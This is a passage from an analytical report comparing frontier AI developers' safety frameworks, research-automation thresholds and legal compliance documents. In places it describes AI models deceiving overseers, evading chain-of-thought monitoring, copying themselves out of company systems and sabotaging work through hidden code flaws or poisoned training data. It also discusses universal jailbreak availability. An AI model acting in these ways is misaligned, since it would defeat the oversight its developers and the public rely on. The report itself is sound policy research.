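The first two routes are dangerous because of how fast new risks could develop. Anthropic reasons that automated AI research alone could bring on all the other threats in its policy very quickly. In Meta's scenario, new capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. A developer in that position would release models without knowing what they can do.

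Oversight could fail even if testing kept up. OpenAI fears that its current practices would not be enough to identify and reduce new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system. Anthropic explains that this might happen because, by the time AI systems can automate research, they may also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. If they are good at deception, people have to consider that the systems may have manipulated the key evidence.

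Google gives the fullest account of theft. Someone who stole a model that speeds up research could use it to build more powerful ones. If the model could fully automate research, a thief with enough computing power might soon have capabilities far beyond Google's other critical levels. Google adds that security protects against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

Anthropic is the most explicit about shifts in power. Its threshold covers rapid research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, because sudden progress in any of these fields could disrupt the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to the current strengths of AI systems. Google mentions "structural risks" but does not describe them.

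### The thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Meta

| Developer and level | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
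| Google, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates | Security level 3; a safety case before external or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Security level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt; a safety case, as above |
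| Meta, Loss of Control 1 | The model can complete research tasks typical of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, "and/or" AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | Further analysis to decide between a high and a critical rating |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. At the Critical level, an equivalent step would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. The lagging indicator comes very late. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met and OpenAI had confirmation that it should stop.

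OpenAI intends its High level to prevent such a late start. By the time a model reaches High, the company expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. But the only safeguard it lists at High is security, which protects against theft more than against a loss of oversight.

Google recommends less security for acceleration than for automation. It expects acceleration to come from several models built into a company's workflows, so someone who stole only one model's weights would gain less. Google can also use its own rate of progress as evidence for both levels, because it does not expect any other group to try much harder than Google to draw out a model's abilities in AI research. For misuse, it has to assume that outsiders may work harder at this than its testers.

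Google does not quantify "substantially", but Meta, which uses almost the same phrase, offers a test based on benchmark saturation. A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Meta would consider progress substantially faster if, in several major fields of ability, its model saturated benchmarks within six months of their release. In each field, it would have to do so on at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period.

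Suppose researchers release one mathematics benchmark in January and another the following January. If Meta's model saturates each benchmark by June of the year it was released, mathematics meets the test. Meta would then look for the same pattern in other fields, such as scientific knowledge and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

An outsider could check most of this, but the result depends on how hard the benchmarks are. If researchers respond to rapid progress by writing much harder benchmarks, models may take a year to saturate them even though progress has sped up. The test also doesn't identify the cause of faster progress, so a large purchase of computer chips could produce the same pattern as automated research.

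### Anthropic's successive definitions

Anthropic has changed what it measures more than the other developers have. It first measured whether a model could do a junior employee's work, and it now looks mainly at the overall pace of AI progress.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically speeding up AI development, under one heading |
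| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | AI R&D-4: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerating "the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams. The working test is whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
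| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to progress in overall AI capabilities |
| Wording in force in November 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that meets further conditions |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds with a simpler checkpoint. If a model could not independently perform a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, it was not close to automating research. Meta's first test for its scenario also starts at two hours. Such a checkpoint takes little effort, but once a model passes it, a developer needs other evidence.

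Version 3.0 moved the threshold away from any particular job. This makes sense given the harm Anthropic has in mind, because replacing junior staff might barely change the pace of research if senior staff or computing power is the constraint. But a job is easier to observe than a rate of progress. Managers can check whether an AI system does a colleague's work, whereas identifying a doubling in the rate of progress requires a measure of capability, a baseline and an explanation of what caused the change.

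The current wording addresses the last two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's policy with its stock-market filings, the company uses two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the other is the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

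Whether the pace of progress has doubled can depend on the baseline. Suppose that, on an invented capability index, Anthropic would expect a gain of 12 points a year without AI help, and the fastest gain it has seen without such help was 15 points a year. If the index now rises by 26 points a year, the pace is more than double the first baseline (26 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.2) but less than double the second (26 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.7). If the pace has to be double both baselines, it does not reach the threshold.

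### Why doubling productivity need not double progress

Anthropic acknowledged that "doubling the rate of progress" in version 3.0 could refer to overall AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and said in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. It called the change minor, but the two readings can differ greatly.

Suppose a typical research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four weeks planning, writing code and studying results, and six weeks waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of computers. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity, their work takes two weeks instead of four, but the experiments still take six. The project now takes eight weeks, so research moves 1.25 times as fast (10 ÷ 8).

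In general, if w is the share of the project that consists of researchers' work and p is the increase in their productivity:

speed of research = 1 / (w/p + 1 − w)

Better research is also only one source of AI progress, since companies also make models more capable by training them with more computing power. Suppose each source accounts for half of a normal year's progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. The overall pace is then 0.5 + 0.5 × the speed of research.

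| Researchers' productivity | Length of project | Speed of research | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 weeks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | 8 weeks | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Five times as high | 6.8 weeks | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 6 weeks | 1.67 | 1.33 |

With these figures, doubling productivity makes AI progress only about 13 per cent faster, and no increase in productivity could double it. The figures are made up, but whatever figures are used, doubling productivity doubles progress in this model only if researchers' work is the sole input.

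The calculation could understate the effect of AI, because it assumes that experiments always take six weeks. If AI also halved the computing time the experiments needed, the project would take five weeks and research would move twice as fast. Even then, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the growth in computing power.

The distinction also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps researchers. If giving each researcher an assistant roughly doubled their productivity, a model could reach that level while overall progress was only 13 per cent faster, which is still far below Anthropic's threshold.

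Suppose AI systems doubled the overall pace of AI progress at every company. Anthropic's threshold would be met if the other conditions held, and Google's acceleration level would probably be met too, depending on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's model would almost certainly be at its High capability level. But OpenAI would not have to halt development unless it also had a superhuman research agent, because a doubling is much less than the fivefold increase in its lagging indicator. The outcome under Meta's framework would depend on the benchmarks.

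### Whether developers have crossed their thresholds

Anthropic's published findings came closer to the threshold during 2026, and in November the company announced that it had met it.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed AI R&D-4, but confidently ruling this out is becoming harder |
| August | Leading indicators show acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
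| September | No sustained twofold acceleration |
| 2 November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress |

The August finding was already close. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed its models had since been a key factor in sustaining it. METR reviewed the unredacted text of this part of the risk report. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not.

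A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below 2, and any measure of AI progress probably has a larger error than that. The estimate alone therefore could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The answer would have to depend on judgements about causes and baselines.

The November findings are compatible, though they look contradictory. The system card for Mythos 5.2 assesses one model, which Anthropic said did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The stock-market filing of 10 November covers the company's research as a whole. Anthropic said there that it had based its determination on expected future models and its overall progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

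Anthropic had good reason to include expectations in the definition. Benchmarks measure finished models, so a faster trend appears only after the research that produced it. The company said on 2 November that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards. A threshold that required proof from past models would repeat that delay. But outsiders can check a past trend more easily than a forecast.

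It is less clear what the determination changes. The filing says that Anthropic is still evaluating the implications. Its policy already sets out several plans for this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which Anthropic had launched by April;
- central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or by other AI systems;
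- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, including study of the model's internal workings;
- internal testers who find more jailbreaks than all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined.

These measures would help people see what automated research is doing and make a model harder to steal or misuse, but none of them would slow the research down.

The determination also does not by itself trigger either of Anthropic's promises to delay, because both depend on its competitors as well. A finding about Anthropic's own future models does not establish how far competitors have got or how good their safeguards are.

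UA.News reports that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create new frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. A system that needs this direction does not fully automate research, so it does not match the description of the Critical level.

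The intern may not reach the High threshold, because OpenAI defines the intern by the length of the tasks it can complete and High by the effect on every researcher's work. A system that can finish a three-day task might help a few teams a great deal and others hardly at all. To apply the High threshold, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' output with their 2024 baseline.

### Whether the threshold needs a named harm

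A critic could object that these thresholds are not tied to any measurable harm. A biological threshold ultimately concerns deaths, but a company could do research twice as fast for years without hurting anyone. Without a harm to work back from, Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five may both be arbitrary.

The objection is a particular problem for OpenAI and Meta, whose criteria require a causal pathway to severe or catastrophic harm. When OpenAI made self-improvement a Tracked Category, it described the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" with severe consequences that would be hard to predict. This description explains why nobody can list the consequences, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's requirement that tests closely follow the potential for a specific severe harm.

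The best reply is that speed matters relative to the time needed to prepare, which can be measured. Suppose a developer normally sees a dangerous ability coming 18 months in advance and needs 12 months to build safeguards, leaving six months to spare. If progress doubles in speed but safeguards still take 12 months, the warning shrinks to nine months, and the model is dangerous for three months before the safeguards are ready. At five times the speed, the warning is 3.6 months and the gap is 8.4 months.

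The harm in those months is whatever the other thresholds describe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Research automation makes that harm more likely by leaving the developer less time to prevent it, so the threshold for research automation addresses an indirect harm. This developer runs out of time once progress is more than 1.5 times as fast as normal (18 ÷ 12), so the threshold should be no higher than that, and one set at twice the normal speed would be too late.

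The same reasoning applies to testing. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month interval contains as much change as a year used to. At OpenAI's fivefold rate, six months would contain two and a half years' worth.

But the reply holds only if preparation doesn't speed up too. If AI systems also halved the time needed to build safeguards, the developer in the example would need six months and have nine. Faster research could then leave the developer no less safe than before, and AI might even improve safeguards faster than it improves dangerous capabilities.

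Some protective work would not keep pace with automated AI research. Participants in the biology trial described earlier needed eight weeks in a laboratory, and faster coding would not have made their cells grow faster. Anthropic has already found that more powerful models arrive before such trials end. Governments also take time to pass laws, and the makers of vulnerable software have to get their customers to install fixes. Other work, such as writing automated tests, could become much faster. The case for a research threshold is therefore strongest for dangers whose safeguards depend on slow work by people outside the developer's research teams.

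The choice of figures is poorly justified. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic do not state in their frameworks how long their safeguards take to build or how much warning they expect, so a reader cannot tell whether a factor of two is cautious or too late. A developer could estimate both from its own records and set the threshold accordingly.

The figures will matter more if they become law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that improve their successors in a repeating cycle. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need a measure of speed that it could check independently. Anthropic's determination in November relied partly on forecasts, and METR has said that Anthropic's redactions prevented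 it from reporting some forecasts for future models.

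## The separate frameworks written for California and the European Union

California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks and document how they do it. To meet these requirements, OpenAI has published a second framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has published one alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company's second framework lists different harms from its first.

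### What the two sets of rules cover

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, put it into practice and report their assessments of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to keep developers accountable.

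The California Legislature counts a foreseeable and material risk as catastrophic if a frontier model would materially contribute to harm on the scale that xAI later adopted as its standard: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The full definition, which xAI (2025) reproduces in its framework, also requires the model to do one of three things:

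- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is a rough threat model, and it leaves out much ordinary misuse. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a power grid and causes $2 billion of damage. The definition covers the attack if the model runs it alone, but seems to exclude it if the gang directs each step, because people are then supervising the model. Manipulation is not on the list, and the single-incident rule would probably exclude the hypothetical $20 billion fraud wave, which consists of four million separate thefts of $5,000.

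The European rules are broader. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and they can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code on severe risks, applies only to these providers. Those who sign it commit to creating, implementing and updating their own framework.

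CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025), they must then develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in the real world.

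The two sets of rules also have different audiences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish their disclosures, while the AI Act requires them to inform regulators.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is the framework that California law requires, but in the EU it is only a public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, so EU regulators may have a fuller account than the public does.

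OpenAI identifies risks by combining its own research with advice from academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and government agencies, including the European Commission. It develops threat models and risk scenarios from this material but does not include the scenarios in the document. This process produces the same four risk categories that the Code specifies.

The wording also follows the rules closely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, describes cyber offence and CBRN risks in almost the same words as OpenAI. OpenAI's description of loss of control takes from the European rules the idea that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, and from California's the references to evading control and to murder, assault, extortion and theft.

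OpenAI divides three of the four categories into tiers.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations | Creates zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
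| CBRN | Gives minimal advantage over public information, or minor uplift to experts | Enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |
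| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI assigns a model to a tier by testing it and then using expert judgement, much as it does when applying the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it may assume that the model has.

### How OpenAI's two documents differ

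For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. The cyber entry adds some detail at Tier 2. It identifies the attackers as small organisations, whereas the High threshold describes no attacker, and it gives examples of what a model could do, such as running a long, stealthy campaign or a short, aggressive one.

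In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the severe harm behind these tiers includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. This standard is tens of times lower for deaths and at least a hundred times lower for financial losses than the one in the Preparedness Framework, yet the capability thresholds barely changed.

If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the definition of harm, a smaller harm should normally have led to a lower threshold. A model at Tier 1 can give material help to hackers who use known methods, and OpenAI's examples for that tier include campaigns against several organisations. Such a campaign could plausibly cost $1 billion. OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving the thresholds unchanged, but it doesn't give any, so the legal definition of harm appears to have had little influence on the thresholds.

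The loss-of-control tiers cover long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, which the Preparedness Framework lists only as Research Categories. A model can reach Tier 2 partly by evading monitoring of its chain of thought. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement. The tiers combine ability with deception, so a model that hides its actions very well but works below expert level fits neither Tier 1, where deception is rare, nor Tier 2, where the model matches an expert.

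AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the new document includes it only as one possible cause of loss of control. The new document also omits OpenAI's measures of research automation, such as a fivefold increase in the pace of progress.

OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its list 13 months after it dropped persuasion. It now includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democracy. METR's template also covers manipulating individual high-stakes decision-makers, which OpenAI does not mention. That case is closer to the most dangerous ability in OpenAI's 2023 beta, convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest.

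Its approach has also hardly changed since it dropped persuasion. It still relies mainly on measures other than pre-release testing, such as monitoring after release. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three categories but is still developing a way to assess this one. Without a tier, a model's persuasive ability alone cannot move the model into a higher category before release.

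The documents also differ in what they require after a high rating. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at Critical, while the new document has no equivalent requirement at Tier 3. OpenAI promises there not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk, but it does not match safeguards to tiers.

METR's template shows how a developer could do this by tying a capability threshold to specific safeguards. In its sample cyber tier, a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must reach the third level of RAND's security scale. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR does not claim that these safeguards would be sufficient.

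### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it plans to comply with California's AI safety law. The framework sorts models into tiers for each risk and describes Anthropic's safeguards.

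Anthropic initially described the document as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. By July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation to that description. California's definition does not mention manipulation, but the EU Code does.

The table compares the lists of both companies with the rules. The entries for Anthropic's policy refer to version 3.4.

| | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | AI research automation |
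|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's definition | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code's specified risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate risk |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Thresholds | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons only | Research Categories, without thresholds | No | Thresholds |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers | Tiers for biological and chemical weapons only | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Listed, without tiers | Part of loss of control |
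| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only | Threshold for sabotage by AI systems | No | Threshold |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |

Anthropic's two lists differ most on cyberattacks, which the company must assess under the compliance framework although its own policy sets no threshold for them. Anthropic removed cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy two months after publishing the compliance framework, which covers all of them. It may have considered the compliance framework a better place for these risks, but it did not give that as a reason.

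Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that it may go beyond the law or differ from it. Keeping this policy separate from the framework the law requires could have legal consequences. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns that misleading statements may now expose developers to civil liability, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Companies therefore have a reason to keep uncertain or ambitious promises out of the document the state can enforce. A public finding that it had broken the law might matter more to a leading developer than a fine of that size, which would matter little.

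### Developers that changed their main framework

xAI did not write a second framework. It adapted its existing one, first to California's law and then to the European Code, whose safety chapter was the only one it had signed, according to the European Commission (2025). In December 2025, xAI wrote about two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. In June 2026, xAI (2026) named the Code's four risks and credited the Code in footnotes.

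xAI's June version lists more risks than the December one but explains less. In December, xAI argued that its models posed an acceptable nuclear risk because they were not trained on secret nuclear information and because governments tightly control the materials. The June version omits this argument. It also has no section on manipulation, though it has one on each of the other three risks.

Part of xAI's June text matches OpenAI's document from a month earlier word for word. In both, the company says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but only OpenAI sets out such tiers. xAI may mention them because it copied the passage or because both companies used the same template.

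Microsoft also changed its main framework, adding loss of control and manipulation after the new rules appeared. It is less clear how Google and Meta meet their legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google and Meta among five developers that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers all four of the Code's risks, while Meta's covers all but manipulation. Meta did not appear among the Code's signatories in August 2025.

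### Whether the rules improved the threat models

The rules have made the lists more complete. Anthropic now has a framework that covers cyberattacks, and OpenAI has published tiers for models that evade monitoring. The lists are also easier to compare because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use the same four headings. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion provide a common reference point for developers such as Google and Anthropic, whose main frameworks do not quantify severe harm.

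Frameworks written to comply with the law may also be harder to abandon. Anthropic argues that the law prevents developers from quietly dropping their commitments as competition grows. OpenAI promises to review its second framework at least once a year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. By contrast, OpenAI has not yet delivered the promised rewrite of its Preparedness Framework.

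There is also evidence that companies do little more than the rules specify. Signatories to the Code are supposed to look beyond its four risks, but OpenAI and xAI list no others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly finds that most developers score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Manipulation is the risk that several companies added most recently, but OpenAI sets no tiers for it, xAI has no section on it and Microsoft sets no threshold for it.

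The older documents also remain more important for major decisions. When OpenAI classified Astra in September 2026, it used the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, although the newer document had an almost identical Tier 3. Anthropic's promises to delay a model are in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The newer frameworks could still affect how the companies test and monitor their models, but neither company has publicly said that its newer framework led it to delay or withhold a model.

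One way to choose between the two readings is to ask which models a developer would treat differently because of its second framework. Anthropic would treat a model differently if it were exceptionally good at hacking, which is a substantial gain. OpenAI might do so for a model that could hide from its monitors, if the company acts on its exploratory tiers. A model that was exceptionally good at persuading people would not reach a threshold in either of OpenAI's documents, so putting manipulation on the list has so far changed little.

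## Where the reasoning is published and what is withheld

A capability threshold is the conclusion of a threat model. Frameworks rarely include the reasoning behind that conclusion, so readers have to look for it in other documents, many of which cover a single AI model. Developers keep some of the reasoning private and have not yet worked out other parts.

### Which documents contain the reasoning

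| Publisher | Documents | What they add to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports; sabotage risk reports; a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards; system cards | The length of an attacker's project, ways of getting access to a model, likelihood in words |
| OpenAI | System cards, research papers and posts such as the one on Astra | The harm pathways that matter for a particular model, with test results |
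| Google DeepMind | Research papers and model reports, such as the 217-page one on Gemini 4 Argon | A threat-model section for each field |
| Meta | A preparedness report for each new frontier model it releases | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for the release |
| Frontier Model Forum | Issue briefs | Obstacles and test methods on which its members agree |

Anthropic's risk reports contain the most detailed published reasoning. When version 3.0 of the policy introduced them, GovAI wrote that no other frontier AI company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. For each threat model in the February 2026 report, Anthropic describes the threat, AI's role in it, the possible damage, the likelihood and the reason for prioritizing it. It then reviews the evidence on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It rates that risk twice, once as an addition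 to the risk from other developers' models and once as the level the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

The risk report format grew out of reports on sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk as of early summer 2025 in a pilot report. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. The full risk report from the same month divides sabotage into eight named pathways, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for later models and interference with decisions inside governments. The policy uses the phrase "substantially higher odds" of a later catastrophe, and in the full report Anthropic gives a rise of 50 per cent or more as an example.

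The May 2025 report presented evidence that Anthropic's filters, which check requests and answers in real time, could block help with weapons. Risk reports now generally include this kind of evidence.

Meta's preparedness reports concentrate on testing. Meta promises to describe how much time and effort went into drawing out a model's abilities, what access outside testers had, and any known problem that could make test results a poor guide to real use. It also has to update a report after a major incident or when it releases a previously closed model for download. These rules do not require Meta to describe the steps of its threat scenarios.

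### Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, from policy to finding

The policy sentence on known chemical and biological weapons does not include an obstacle, a length of time or a probability, but the February risk report gives some of these.

In that report, Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because a model could lower the barriers of knowledge and skill that keep most people from using them. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of that size, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks, and the authorities could detect some of them before the combined harm became catastrophic. The sentence in the policy treats both kinds of weapon alike, so someone who read only the policy would not know that Anthropic worries mainly about biological ones.

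The report depends most on Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert's project would take months and require asking the model dozens of questions over weeks or longer. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, and less about tricks that work briefly or make the answers worse. It had earlier predicted that publicly known universal jailbreaks of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

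At the predicted rate, an attacker working on a 100-day project would have the model's help on 10 to 20 days, which would seriously handicap someone who needs guidance throughout. But if one long session were enough to produce a usable plan, the attacker would only have to wait for a day when the model's help was available. Anthropic thinks this is less likely but admits it cannot be confident. In February, it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, although the ones it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

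The report also contains a number for the policy's phrase "significantly help". Participants in a trial spent two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.00 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
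| Threshold for ASL-3 safeguards | 70% (25% × 2.8) | 2.80 |

Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but 70 per cent lies within its margin of error, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's decision to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The table of results does not include the reason for setting the threshold at 2.8. Opus 4's result measures the quality of a written plan, not the chance of carrying it out, and every participant who used the model made critical errors. The figure is not directly comparable with the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory trial with novices, which measured something different.

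Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, the main subject of the report. It reserves such expensive trials for models that might not need ASL-3 safeguards. That is a sensible use of money, but it means Anthropic did not measure the uplift from its most capable model at the time.

Anthropic illustrates the scale of harm by referring to COVID-19 and citing estimates such as $8.5 trillion in lost world output over two years, but these figures do not set a minimum. The report does not estimate how many people might attempt an attack or how often they would succeed at each step. Its rating of the risk, "very low but not negligible", is therefore based on judgement rather than calculation. Anthropic's stated reasons are that it is unsure how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance of practical know-how, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

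In February, Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the threshold. It now treats several models as able to give significant help with known weapons, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the company's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic set its policy on novel weapons before working out which kinds of help would matter most, writing in February that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" on this question. It described the attackers as moderately well-resourced programmes and noted evidence that some states run secret programmes. It compared the model's role to that of a team of world-class experts. It then listed three events that would all have to happen: a well-resourced group tries to design such a weapon, succeeds, and releases it on purpose or by accident.

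Anthropic calls each event plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, but gives no figures. Those words could describe a wide range of probabilities. Many people would call an event plausible at either 10 or 30 per cent. If each of the three events has a 10 per cent chance given the ones before it, the sequence has a chance of 1 in 1,000. At 30 per cent each, the chance is 27 times as high.

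The missing threat model also made the test results hard to interpret. On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. In a separate trial, PhD-level experts using the model produced protocols with an average of 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic considers 1.8 enough to rule out the danger. Anthropic had not yet said whether it believed weapons programmes were held back by a shortage of ideas, which would make the first result alarming, or by the need for reliable detailed plans, which would make the second reassuring.

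In May, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy identified scarce human expertise as the main barrier. The next risk report followed on 14 August. In it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, "significantly help", the same finding could have put the models over the threshold, depending on how large a catastrophe they made possible. A reader needs both the policy and the risk report to notice this.

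The tests have lagged behind the new wording. The newest automated test for novel weapons that the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 knew of appeared on 28 May, two days after that wording took effect. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urges Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run more trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments.

The table shows where each assumption first appears along the trail.

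| Assumption | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Policy | Policy, with more detail in the February report |
| Main obstacle | February report, in general terms | Policy, version 3.3 |
| Length of the project | February report | Not given |
| Amount of help required | February report, for one planning test | Policy, version 3.3 |
| Size of harm | February report, by comparison with COVID-19 | Policy |
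| Probability of an attack | In words only | In words only |
| Number of likely attackers | Not given | Not given |
| Chance of success at each step | Not given | Not given |

### The reasons for withholding detail

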